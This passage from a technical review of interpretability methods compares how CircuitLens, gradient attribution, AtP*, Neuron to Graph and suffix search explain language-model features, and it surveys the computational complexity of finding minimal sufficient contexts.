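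Next, CircuitLens computes z-scores for all head–token pairs and keeps the outliers. A token stays visible if it belongs to an outlier pair or if the latent fires on it directly. CircuitLens masks all other tokens.

Before writing any labels, the method also groups the passages. For each passage, it lists the earlier latents and attention heads that contributed strongly, recording the heads' contributions by relative position. The similarity of two passages is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar passages. A language model, given only the masked passages, describes each cluster in a sentence, and a final step merges the sentences into one label.

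Clustering helps with latents that respond to several unrelated things. In Gemma-2-2B, latents averaged 1.05 clusters in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. But clustering can split a single concept. For example, one latent fires on colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothing. A fine setting produced one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers, and treated a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. A coarser setting put all of these in one cluster.

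The labels were evaluated on Gemma-2-2B with FADE, a framework that uses a language model as a judge. Three of its measures concern what activates the feature, and each has a maximum of 1:

- Clarity measures whether new text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness measures whether existing passages that match the label activate it more strongly than random ones.
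- Purity measures whether the passages that activate it are mostly ones that match the label.

The baseline, MaxAct\*, shows the label-writer 15 strongly activating passages with the activating tokens marked. The table gives averages of the published scores across the ten layers tested.

| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
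| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With the larger dataset, CircuitLens had higher clarity than MaxAct\* in all ten layers, but higher purity in only five. With the smaller dataset, it did worse on all three averages. The two CircuitLens rows also differ in how passages were chosen, because the larger dataset supplied only strong activations.

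These results are encouraging for the labels but provide less evidence about the token scores. CircuitLens differs from the baseline in its masking, clustering and two-stage labeling, and no comparison isolates the effect of masking. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also don't report running Gemma on the masked passages, so we don't know how often the visible tokens are even padding-sufficient. The clarity test does run the model, but on new text written from the finished label.

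Their companion method, WeightLens, does include such a check. It uses the model's weights to find tokens strongly connected to a latent, then runs each candidate alone through the model and discards those that don't activate the latent. For the "all" latent in layer 20, the strongest candidates from the embeddings were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it.

The main attraction of CircuitLens is its speed. Scoring and clustering 100 passages for each of 1,000 latents took about 8 hours on one A100 GPU, or roughly 0.3 seconds per passage. At that rate, a layer with 16,384 latents would take about 131 GPU-hours, plus 5 hours to record the activations for all layers.

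### Saturation

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a word is a large change. The difference matters most where the activation has levelled off (saturation). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network that has two inputs, either of which can produce the full output alone.

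The same arithmetic applies to an idealised version of the "don't stop" neuron. Let $n$ be 1 if "don't" is present and 0 otherwise, let $c$ do the same for "can't", and let the activation be

$$a = \min(1,\, n + c).$$

In "We don't and can't stop", both words are present, so $n + c = 2$ and the activation is 1. A small change to either word leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero, as is gradient times input. Leave-one-out, which removes one word and reruns the model, also gives zero because the other word keeps the activation at 1. All three methods score both words as irrelevant, although the neuron wouldn't fire if both were removed.

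Integrated gradients avoid this. Along the line from the zero baseline, the activation is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each word's gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each word scores 1/2. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, gives the same scores in a single backward pass by comparing each unit's activation with its value on a reference input.

But the scores of 1/2 don't show that either word is sufficient alone. Suppose instead that the activation is $n \times c$, so the feature activates only when both words are present. Sarpong and Commey also get 1/2 for each input to this function from a zero baseline. The table compares the two cases.

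| Activation | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Minimal sufficient contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, n+c)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | {don't}, {can't} |
| $n \times c$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | {don't, can't} |

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they say applies to any method that gives each input a single importance score. Such scores cannot show that a model combines inputs with "and" or another logical operation.

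Plain gradients do better on the "bark" feature, which fires if "dog" is present unless "tree" is there without "loud". One way to write its activation is

$$a = \text{dog}\,\big(1 - \text{tree}\,(1 - \text{loud})\big).$$

With all three words present, the gradients are 1 for "dog", 0 for "tree" and 1 for "loud". A single backward pass picks out {dog, loud}, which is the only minimal strictly sufficient context. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. They correctly mark "tree" as a suppressor, but a threshold of 1/2 would keep only "dog", which isn't strictly sufficient.

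The plain gradient's success here depends on the formula. Doubling the expression and capping it at 1 leaves the activation unchanged for every combination of present and absent words, so the sufficient contexts don't change. But the activation is now flat around the full text, so all three gradients are zero. Unlike sufficiency under word replacement, gradients depend on how the model behaves between real inputs.

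To test how common saturation is in practice, Sundararajan and colleagues took the first ten words from each of 20 random sections of text and scaled the embeddings from zero up to their real values. For nearly all of them, the LSTM's prediction changed along the way and had levelled off by the time the embeddings reached their real values. They also found saturation in the intermediate layers of an image classifier, so it isn't only an effect of converting the final scores into probabilities. They hypothesize that gradients are large while a network is learning to use an input, then shrink once it has learned to use it well.

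### Cancellation and the AtP\* experiments

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) contains the most thorough measurements of what gradients miss in language models. It studies the model's components rather than its input tokens. Activation patching measures a component's importance by replacing its value with its value on another prompt, then rerunning the rest of the model. This is accurate but takes a lot of compute. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each position.

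Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each component's change in value by its gradient. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues use it to make a shortlist, then verify each component on it with real patching. This step catches components whose effects AtP overestimated, so they worry mainly about false negatives, which are important components that AtP ranks too low to make the shortlist, and they found two causes of these.

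The first is saturation in attention. When a head gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change in the inputs to the attention calculation barely changes that weight. If a patch would lower the weight from 0.99 to 0.5, a linear estimate from the gradient gives a drop of only about 0.05, a tenth of the real one. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patch and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

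The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer removes the indirect effects that pass through it, so they can't cancel the direct effect in that estimate. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

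The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and verify the components with the largest real effects on next-token prediction. AtP beat every alternative tested, including patching components in random order or in groups. AtP\*, the version with both repairs, found important components that plain AtP had missed. Most of the gain for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped more on single pairs of prompts than when results were averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

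Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large the remaining misses could be. They patch many random sets of components and compare the average effects of sets with and without a given component. A statistical test gives an upper limit, at up to 99.9% confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The limit relies on the effects of separate components roughly adding up.

This is good evidence that gradients can produce a useful shortlist, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to tokens. Replacing a token changes all the model's activations at that position from the first layer on, a much larger change than patching one neuron, and Kramár and colleagues expect linear estimates to be less reliable for large changes. They also judge estimates against the effect of changing one component at a time. By that standard, a score of zero for both "don't" and "can't"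 in the saturated example would count as correct, because changing either one alone has no effect.

### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey's survey organises attribution methods by five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline, which altered inputs to sample, and which quantity to preserve when passing credit back through the layers. They argue that every method makes some of these choices, so no score is free of assumptions.

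The choice of baseline can completely change an explanation. For the feature $n \times c$, a baseline with neither word gives each word a score of 1/2. If the baseline already contains "don't", then "don't" scores 0 and "can't" scores 1. Both answers are correct, but they explain different changes. Choosing a baseline is similar to choosing a replacement rule for a sufficient context. If the baseline is a row of padding tokens, integrated gradients explain why the activation is higher than it is on padding. Unlike a padding test, they also depend on mixtures of padding and real embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend such intermediate inputs by arguing that networks treat their inputs as continuous numbers.

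The survey compares methods by the mathematical properties they satisfy. One property requires that when the input and baseline differ in only one place and produce different outputs, that place gets a nonzero score. Integrated gradients satisfy both this property and completeness, while plain gradients satisfy neither because functions can saturate. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

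Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item reporting checklist that covers the number being explained, the unit of text, the baseline, the sampling or path, and the results of tests such as randomising the model's weights. Truncation makes such reporting more important because changing the cut-off can add or remove a word from the explanation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, for example, state the z-score cut-offs for WeightLens but not the cut-off for head–token pairs in CircuitLens.

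The survey calls attribution for large language models "largely an open problem". The reasons include the compute needed for gradients in very large models, uncertainty over whether to score tokens or longer spans, and variation in the outputs from the same prompt. The first two problems also apply to features, but the third doesn't, because the text and the model determine a single activation value at the pivot.

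## The case for cutting the context and rerunning the model

The most direct way to find out whether some tokens are enough to make a feature fire is to run the model on those tokens alone. Researchers who do this give up the guarantee that an explanation holds for every replacement text. They try a limited number of shortened texts, keep one on which the feature still fires, and check how well the resulting pattern predicts firing on new text.

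Most of this work relies on suffix search. The search starts with the pivot token alone, adds the context token immediately to its left, then the next one, and stops as soon as the feature fires. For a context $x_1, \dots, x_n$ followed by the pivot $t$, it finds

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : a(x_{n-\ell+1}, \dots, x_n, t) \ge \tau\}.$$

A context of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets but only $n+1$ suffixes, counting the empty one, so the hardness results for minimal sets in general do not apply to suffix search. Searching the suffixes of a 1,000-token context takes at most 1,001 runs of the model.

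The search also works on "We don't and can't stop", the saturated example on which plain gradients fail. It tries "stop" and then "can't stop", on which the neuron fires. It returns "can't", but doesn't show that "don't" would also have worked.

Rerunning the model on a shortened context measures directly whether the feature fires, so the result is certain for the texts tested. The feature fires on the minimal suffix and on no shorter suffix of the same passage.

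### Neuron to Graph

*Neuron to Graph* combined suffix search with two further kinds of edit in 2023. Foote and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long, and used a random half of them to build a description in four steps:

1. **Cut.** Run suffix search with the threshold at half the activation in the full passage.
2. **Pad.** Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token and measure how far the activation falls.
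3. **Substitute.** Ask DistilBERT for likely alternatives to each important token, run the model on the new texts, and keep those with at least half the activation of the shortened passage.
4. **Merge.** Store all the surviving texts in a trie, a tree in which each path spells out one pattern.

The paper calls the second step "saliency", but it involves no gradients. It is occlusion, which means hiding part of the input and observing the effect. The printed formula for a token's importance is

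$$1 - \frac{\text{activation on the original text}}{\text{activation with the token padded}}.$$

The fraction in this formula appears to be inverted. If padding a crucial word lowers the activation from 6.0 to 1.5, the formula gives $1 - 4 = -3$, although the accompanying text treats such a word as important. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, puts the padded activation in the numerator, which gives $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and matches the description in both versions.

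The earlier version set a demanding cut-off for importance. A token had to score above 0.75, so padding it had to remove more than three-quarters of the activation. A word whose padding lowers the activation from 6.0 to 2.0 scores 0.67 and counts as unimportant, even though the activation has fallen below half its original value. The third step is more lenient. If the cut has already lowered the activation from 6.0 to 3.0, a substitute passes with an activation of 1.5, a quarter of the value in the full passage.

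The trie starts at the pivot and runs leftwards through the context. It stores important tokens as they are and replaces the others with wildcards that match any single token. To predict a neuron's activation on new text, a program looks for the current token among the pivots, then matches the preceding tokens against the trie, moving left. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the activation stored there.

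One neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" when the text also contains "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae". The distance between the two varies. As the search lengthened the context, the activation jumped each time the context included another "idae". Foote and colleagues removed the wildcards from drawings of the graph, so a reader sees the two parts of the pattern but not the distance between them. The trie keeps the wildcards, so a path with twelve in a row doesn't match a text with thirteen words in the gap.

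Stored patterns are easy to search and compare. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as pivot, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of otherwise unrelated tokens. The same search on full passages would turn up many irrelevant words. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose context tokens and pivots overlapped by more than 90%. Another neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, one for a Dutch phrase, one for variations on "a fun, over the top" and one for a Swedish phrase.

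### How well the graphs predicted firing

Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. Foote and colleagues then tested each graph on the ten passages they had set aside and compared it with two lookup tables built from the same training passages. The first table stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. The second also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

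Each cell of the table gives average precision, recall and F1, in that order. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The average F1 can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall because Foote and colleagues computed F1 for each neuron before averaging.

| Method | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 / 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.37 |
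| Token lookup | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.82 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.81 / 0.27 |
| Five-token lookup | 0.97 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.26 / 0.28 |

The graphs have the best F1 in every layer. They have slightly lower recall than the token lookup but much higher precision, as one would expect if the retained context words matter. But the five-token lookup is far more precise than the graphs, so the graphs leave out context that the neurons depend on. The graphs' precision falls in later layers, and by layer 5 only 38% of the firings they predict are real, on average. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to more abstract neurons in later layers, which respond to too many different words and contexts for ten passages to cover.

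Even these scores may be too high. The test passages come from the same top 20 as the training passages, so they contain few weaker activations and may contain few near misses such as "bus stop". The model also uses SoLU, an activation function that encourages each neuron to represent a single thing. Foote and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on ordinary models.

### OpenAI's version for autoencoder latents

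Gao and colleagues adopted the method in 2024 to measure precision. Estimating the precision of an English label requires a language model to predict activations across a lot of text, which is extremely expensive with GPT-4. Matching token patterns, by contrast, takes very little compute.

Their version runs the same suffix search, then turns any position that padding can replace into a wildcard and checks whether the pattern depends on where it appears in the text. They built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. Choosing activations at random makes the test harder and more representative than using the strongest passages.

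Gao and colleagues used the explanations to compare two designs of autoencoder. A ReLU autoencoder lets any number of latents be active at once, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. With the same number of latents and a similar number active, explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents and slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times as high). They take this as evidence that ReLU latents have more spurious weak activations. A crude explanation method can therefore be used to rank autoencoders even if it describes many latents poorly.

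The quality of the explanations varies widely. One latent, whose passages contain words such as "pranks" and "Prankster", had an explanation with precision 0.97 and recall 0.56. The explanation for another, whose passages are full of dates, times and serial numbers, had precision 0.06 and recall 0.05. Digits that make the second latent fire in one string probably occur in many others where it doesn't fire, so a list of exact tokens describes it poorly.

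Gao and colleagues also tested how much of GPT-2's computation the explanations could replace. They predicted the latents' values from the token patterns, rebuilt the layer's activations from those predictions and ran the rest of the model. The model predicted text better this way than with a description based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. Autoencoders with more latents, and fewer active at once, gave better results. However, they acknowledge that the method captures "only very simple patterns", and their autoencoders processed at most 64 tokens of context.

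### What a suffix result leaves open

A suffix result applies to one passage and one way of removing text. It doesn't show that the feature will still fire when other words precede the suffix. For example, the feature for "bark" needs "dog" in the context but doesn't fire if "tree" appears without "loud", so adding "tree" before a suffix that contains "dog" but not "loud" would stop it from firing.

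Suffix search can explain the feature differently depending on word order, even though the feature ignores order. In "The dog beside the tree gave a loud bark", the search has to go back as far as "dog", so the shortened text also includes "tree" and "loud". Padding each word in turn then shows that "dog" and "loud" are needed and "tree" isn't, which gives the strictly sufficient set {dog, loud}. In "Near the tree, a loud dog let out a bark", the search stops at "dog" and never reaches the other two words. The explanation is then just "dog", which wrongly predicts that the feature will fire in "Near the tree, a dog let out a bark".

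Testing words one at a time can also miss a requirement. Suppose a different feature fires at "bark" if the context contains "dog" and at least one of "loud" and "sudden". In "The dog gave a loud, sudden bark", the feature still fires when either adjective is replaced with padding, because the other remains. Both adjectives therefore become wildcards, and the resulting pattern also matches "The dog gave a soft, friendly bark", where the feature would not fire. Running the model once more with all the wildcards padded at once would reveal the error, though padding may not be a fair replacement for the words.

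Some words do suppress features in practice. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such words in GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and derived rules for its latents from the weights, without cutting any text. In their simplest rules, called skip-grams, a latent fires at one token if another token occurs anywhere before it. For example, a latent that promotes "English" might fire at "speaks" if a Canadian city occurs earlier. An absence rule adds an exception, such as "Montreal", which suppresses the same latent.

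The paper's estimates of how common suppressors are range from over a fourth of features, already in the first layer, to a majority of the features with skip-gram rules. These estimates are rough, since the search considered only the strongest pair of tokens for each feature. Passages that contained the suppressing token tended to have lower activations. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, where a feature fires only if one word occurs often enough, or more often than another. Such rules are hard to discover from passages where the feature fires, because a suppressor's effect shows up in passages where the feature doesn't fire.

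Suffixes also describe skip-grams poorly because they keep everything between two important words. One first-layer latent fires at "then" after an earlier "If". Three of its passages have five, seven and nine tokens between the two words. Suffix search followed by padding would produce three patterns with different numbers of wildcards, none of which would match a gap of six, whereas a single skip-gram covers all of these gaps.

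Friedman and colleagues tested how well the skip-grams predicted whether each latent was active. They used the 100 texts that activated the latent most strongly and 100 random texts that did not activate it, and held out half of each set for evaluation. Around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well, though that is a long description compared with a single suffix. As with *Neuron to Graph*, the fit was generally worse in later layers.

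Foote and colleagues suggested moving from exact tokens to concepts, and *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides a notation for this. A pattern can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and can restrict the match to a topic such as politics. In tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, these patterns were about as accurate as ordinary labels. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two kinds of natural-language label. However, a language model writes the patterns from ten uncut passages, so it still has to infer which context words mattered. The notation would work equally well with shortened passages.

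### Building contexts from single tokens

Methods that cut passages can only find triggers that the passages contain. An alternative is to start with almost no text and add tokens until the feature fires.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran every token in the vocabulary through GPT-2 small, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. Of the latents they studied in layer 8, 76% activated on at least one token. They also found that the last three tokens alone generally produced a good approximation of the model's internal state after the full text. But a minority of latents didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

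Many latents may need little context partly because of how researchers train autoencoders. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that common short sequences can occur over a million times more often in the training data than an arbitrary one, so training strongly favours memorising them. When they gave autoencoders a separate lookup table for single tokens, fewer than 5% of the latents responded to any token alone. The typical length of a sufficient suffix therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the language model.

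In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DAFI, an AI agent that explains autoencoder latents, a tool for single-token probing. The agent can insert each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and see which ones activate a latent. If the results are unclear, it can try a different template.

Probing found some triggers that were missing from the 45 corpus passages available for the same latent. One latent in layer 18 fired mostly on "the" in its passages. Probing found 22 other tokens that activated it, including "Nel", "Nella" and "Nei", Italian forms that combine "in" with "the". An explanation based on these forms passed every test. The tokens may well occur elsewhere in the corpus, but they were not in the selected passages.

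A second latent in layer 18 shows why the template matters. None of the 255,994 tokens, presented alone, activated it. When the agent put "Despite" in front, four of 50,000 randomly chosen tokens activated it, and a scan of the whole vocabulary then found 39 that did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable". With all other text left out, "Despite" is a minimal sufficient context for each of these pivots, because the latent fires with it and does not fire without it.

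Liu and colleagues scored each explanation on new text, using a language model to write prompts that should activate the latent according to the explanation and near misses that should not. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so an explanation as broad as "stop" would lose points for wrongly predicting that the latent fires on phrases such as "bus stop". The table compares explanations of 100 latents after the agent had refined them.

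| Starting evidence | Activated by prompts that should activate it | Silent on near misses | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Single-token probing | 84.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

Probing did slightly better on near misses but worse on prompts that should have activated the latent. This may be because the agent rarely looked beyond single tokens (it ran further scans for only five of the 100 latents), while corpus passages come with natural context.

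Whether probing takes less computation than a corpus scan depends on how many latents one wants to explain. For a single latent, probing processed an average of about 0.59 million token positions, 87.4% fewer than the 4.72 million in the corpus scan. But one corpus scan serves every latent, while the agent ran its extra scans separately for each one. Over all 100 latents, probing processed 86.2% more positions than the corpus scan. Probing therefore suits a researcher investigating a few latents better than a project to label a whole autoencoder.

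### How much context next-token predictions need

Suffix search also works on a model's output. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the minimum context length of a prediction as the smallest number of final tokens from which the model still gives the correct next token the highest probability, at least 0.2 above the runner-up.

They took 10,000 sequences from each of six collections, including news articles, government reports and book chapters, and tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They kept only sequences where the model's prediction from the full text was correct and confident. To shorten a text, they blocked attention to the earlier tokens instead of deleting them, because deletion would have moved the pivot towards the start. The remaining tokens kept their original positions.

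Between 75% and 80% of sequences needed at most the last 96 tokens, even in documents of up to 7,000 tokens. For long documents, the search started with the last 32 tokens and added 64 at a time, so most sequences passed on the first or second attempt. The same pattern appeared in other languages, computer code, and medical and mathematical text. This supports the assumption behind suffix search that the relevant text is usually nearby. However, the sample may exaggerate the effect because it excludes predictions that were difficult for the model even with the full text.

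The result also depends on what the shortened text has to preserve. Vakilian and colleagues repeated the search with the stricter requirement that the probabilities of all likely next tokens stay close to those from the full text. The table gives the shares for Llama-3-8B.

| Text | Final tokens allowed | Same correct token | Similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
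| News articles | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78% | 32% |

In more than half of the sequences, earlier text still noticeably affected the model's probabilities. A feature might respond to that text even when the most likely next token stays the same. The figures for the correct token are therefore an unreliable measure of how much context a feature needs.

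## How hard minimal sufficient contexts are to compute

Suffix search has only $n+1$ candidates to test, whereas a minimal sufficient context can be any of the $2^n$ subsets of the context, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 tokens. How hard it is to find one depends on whether an algorithm can avoid trying most of these subsets. A computer can sort 100 numbers instantly, for example, even though they have far more than $10^{30}$ possible orderings. Complexity theory measures this difficulty by how running time grows with the size of the input in the worst case.

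### Four kinds of question

Theorists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. Four classes of harder problems matter here, each covering a different form of question.

| Class | Form of the question | Example for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there an X that passes a quick test? | Is there a text of this length on which the feature fires? |
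| coNP | Does every X pass a quick test? | Does the feature keep firing whatever replaces the other tokens? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there an X that passes for every Y? | Do five of the tokens keep it firing whatever replaces the rest? |
| NP^PP | Is there an X that passes for enough of the Ys? | Do five of the tokens keep it firing for 90% of random replacements? |

A "yes" to an NP question has a short proof, the X itself, and a "no" to a coNP question can be proved with a single counterexample. The Σ₂ᵖ question combines the two, so someone who guessed the right five tokens would still have to rule out every counterexample. The NP^PP question requires something like counting, because one counterexample no longer rules out a set of tokens.

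A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP contain problems much harder than any in NP.

### Perceptrons, decision diagrams and neural networks

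Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and outputs. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram checks one input at a time and branches on the answer, never checking the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. The third kind is an MLP made of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

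| Task | Decision diagram | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is strictly sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether some strictly sufficient set has at most $k$ inputs | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the ways of filling in the other inputs that give a "yes" | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P is the counting version of NP. Checking δ-sufficiency involves counting because, when all replacements are equally likely, the probability that the feature fires is the number of replacements for which it fires divided by the number of possible replacements. A fast algorithm can approximate this count closely for perceptrons, but under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can do so for MLPs.

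Perceptrons are easy because each input's contribution is separate. Suppose a feature's activation is

$$4\,\text{dog} + 2\,\text{loud} + \text{big} - 3\,\text{tree},$$

its threshold is 3, and all four words are present. The worst replacement removes every helpful word that the explanation doesn't keep and leaves "tree" in place. If the explanation keeps nothing, the worst-case activation is −3. Keeping "dog" raises it to 1, and keeping "loud" as well raises it to 3, which is enough. Barceló and colleagues prove that adding inputs in order of importance like this always gives a smallest strictly sufficient set.

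For words that are present, this importance equals gradient times input. Saliency truncation is therefore exact for a linear feature, provided the worst-case test sets the cut-off.

The search over subsets can be hard even when checking each one is fast. For decision trees, checking whether a set is sufficient is fast, but finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. The proof converts a known hard problem into a decision tree. In that problem, one must choose as few points as possible in a directed graph so that every other point has an arrow coming from a chosen one.

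For MLPs, checking a single set is already hard. The proof relies on the fact that ReLU units can imitate any logical formula. For example, a network of two units computes the "bark" feature:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{dog} - \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{tree} - \text{loud})\big).$$

The inner unit outputs 1 only when "tree" appears without "loud", and the outer unit then cancels the effect of "dog".

Deciding whether a logical formula is true for all inputs is a standard coNP-complete problem. Given a formula, one can quickly build an MLP that computes it, then run the MLP with every input set to 0. If the output is 0, the formula isn't always true. If the output is 1, the empty set is a strictly sufficient explanation of that output exactly when the output stays at 1 for all inputs, meaning the formula is always true. A fast way to check sufficiency would therefore give a fast way to check whether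 a formula is always true.

The proof of the Σ₂ᵖ result for smallest sets starts from a known problem about formulas, in which the explanation may use only certain variables. Barceló and colleagues enforce this restriction by giving the network $k+1$ copies of each remaining variable. Any $k$ inputs leave out at least one full set of copies, so choosing copies doesn't help. Their hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

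### How the replacement rule changes the difficulty

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues extended the analysis to ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs, and to all three kinds of sufficiency. Finding a smallest sufficient set is:

- NP-complete if the replacement is a fixed baseline, such as padding;
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete for strict sufficiency;
- NP^PP-hard for δ-sufficiency.

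These results reflect how hard it is to check a proposed set under each definition. With padding, checking a set takes one run of the model, so the only difficulty is finding one that passes. Strict sufficiency also requires checking every possible replacement for the tokens outside the set, and δ-sufficiency requires computing a probability over those replacements.

With continuous inputs, a counterexample could involve numbers too long to write down. The proof avoids this problem by specifying which ReLU units are on and which are off. The network is then linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

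Accepting a slightly longer explanation doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. The same paper proves that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, finding a padding-sufficient or δ-sufficient set guaranteed to be within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest size is NP-hard. Keeping the entire context is already within a factor of $n$, provided the smallest set isn't empty, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee much better than that. For strict sufficiency, the paper proves Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for factors of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, which is close to 100 for a context of 10,000 tokens when $\varepsilon$ is small.

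### Why probabilities break greedy deletion

One could settle for a subset-minimal set instead of a smallest one. Strict sufficiency is monotone, so one pass of the deletion algorithm finds such a set.

δ-sufficiency isn't monotone, because keeping a token can rule out replacement texts on which the feature would have fired. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is true if at least one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the first input is 0 and the second is 1. If both vary at random, each being 1 half the time, the function is true with probability 3/4. Keeping only the first input at 0 removes one of the two ways for the function to be true, so the probability falls to 1/2.

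Deletion can get stuck at a drop like this even if it always removes the token whose removal lowers the probability least. Suppose a feature fires at "bark" if the context contains "dog" and the brackets match, meaning that an opening and a closing bracket are either both present or both absent. The text being explained contains "dog" and both brackets. In random replacements, "dog" and each bracket appear independently with probability 0.1.

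| Tokens kept | Probability of firing |
|---|---|
| dog, both brackets | 1 |
| both brackets | 0.1 |
| dog, one bracket | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.82 |

With δ = 0.8, removing any one token lowers the probability far below the limit, so deletion stops with all three tokens kept. But "dog" alone is enough, because two random brackets match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, usually because both are absent. To find this smaller set, the algorithm would have to remove both brackets at once.

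No fast algorithm can avoid all such traps unless P = NP, meaning that every NP problem has a fast algorithm. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* had already proved this for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove it for neural networks, using a dataset whose only replacement text is a row of zeros. This is the same as the padding test if zero stands for padding.

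Their proof starts with a formula $\phi$ and asks whether any inputs make it true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. If setting all inputs to 1 makes $\phi$ true, the answer is yes. Otherwise, one builds a network for

$$\phi' = \phi \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_n)$$

and explains its output when all inputs are 1. The part in brackets makes this output positive, but only while every input stays at 1. A smaller set of inputs can therefore be padding-sufficient only if it makes $\phi$ itself true. If $\phi$ can't be true, the only sufficient set is the full one. If it can, every subset-minimal set leaves something out. Any method that finds a subset-minimal set thus settles the original question.

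The paper adds that the smallest δ-sufficient set for a single input has no bounded approximation, even with one replacement text. This must mean that no constant factor works for all input lengths, because keeping the whole input gives a set at most $n$ times larger than the smallest one. The $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ result is more precise.

### Averaging over a dataset

Greedy search does work if the explanation covers a whole dataset instead of one input. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the feature fires on text $x$ and 0 otherwise. The averaged score of a set of positions $S$ is

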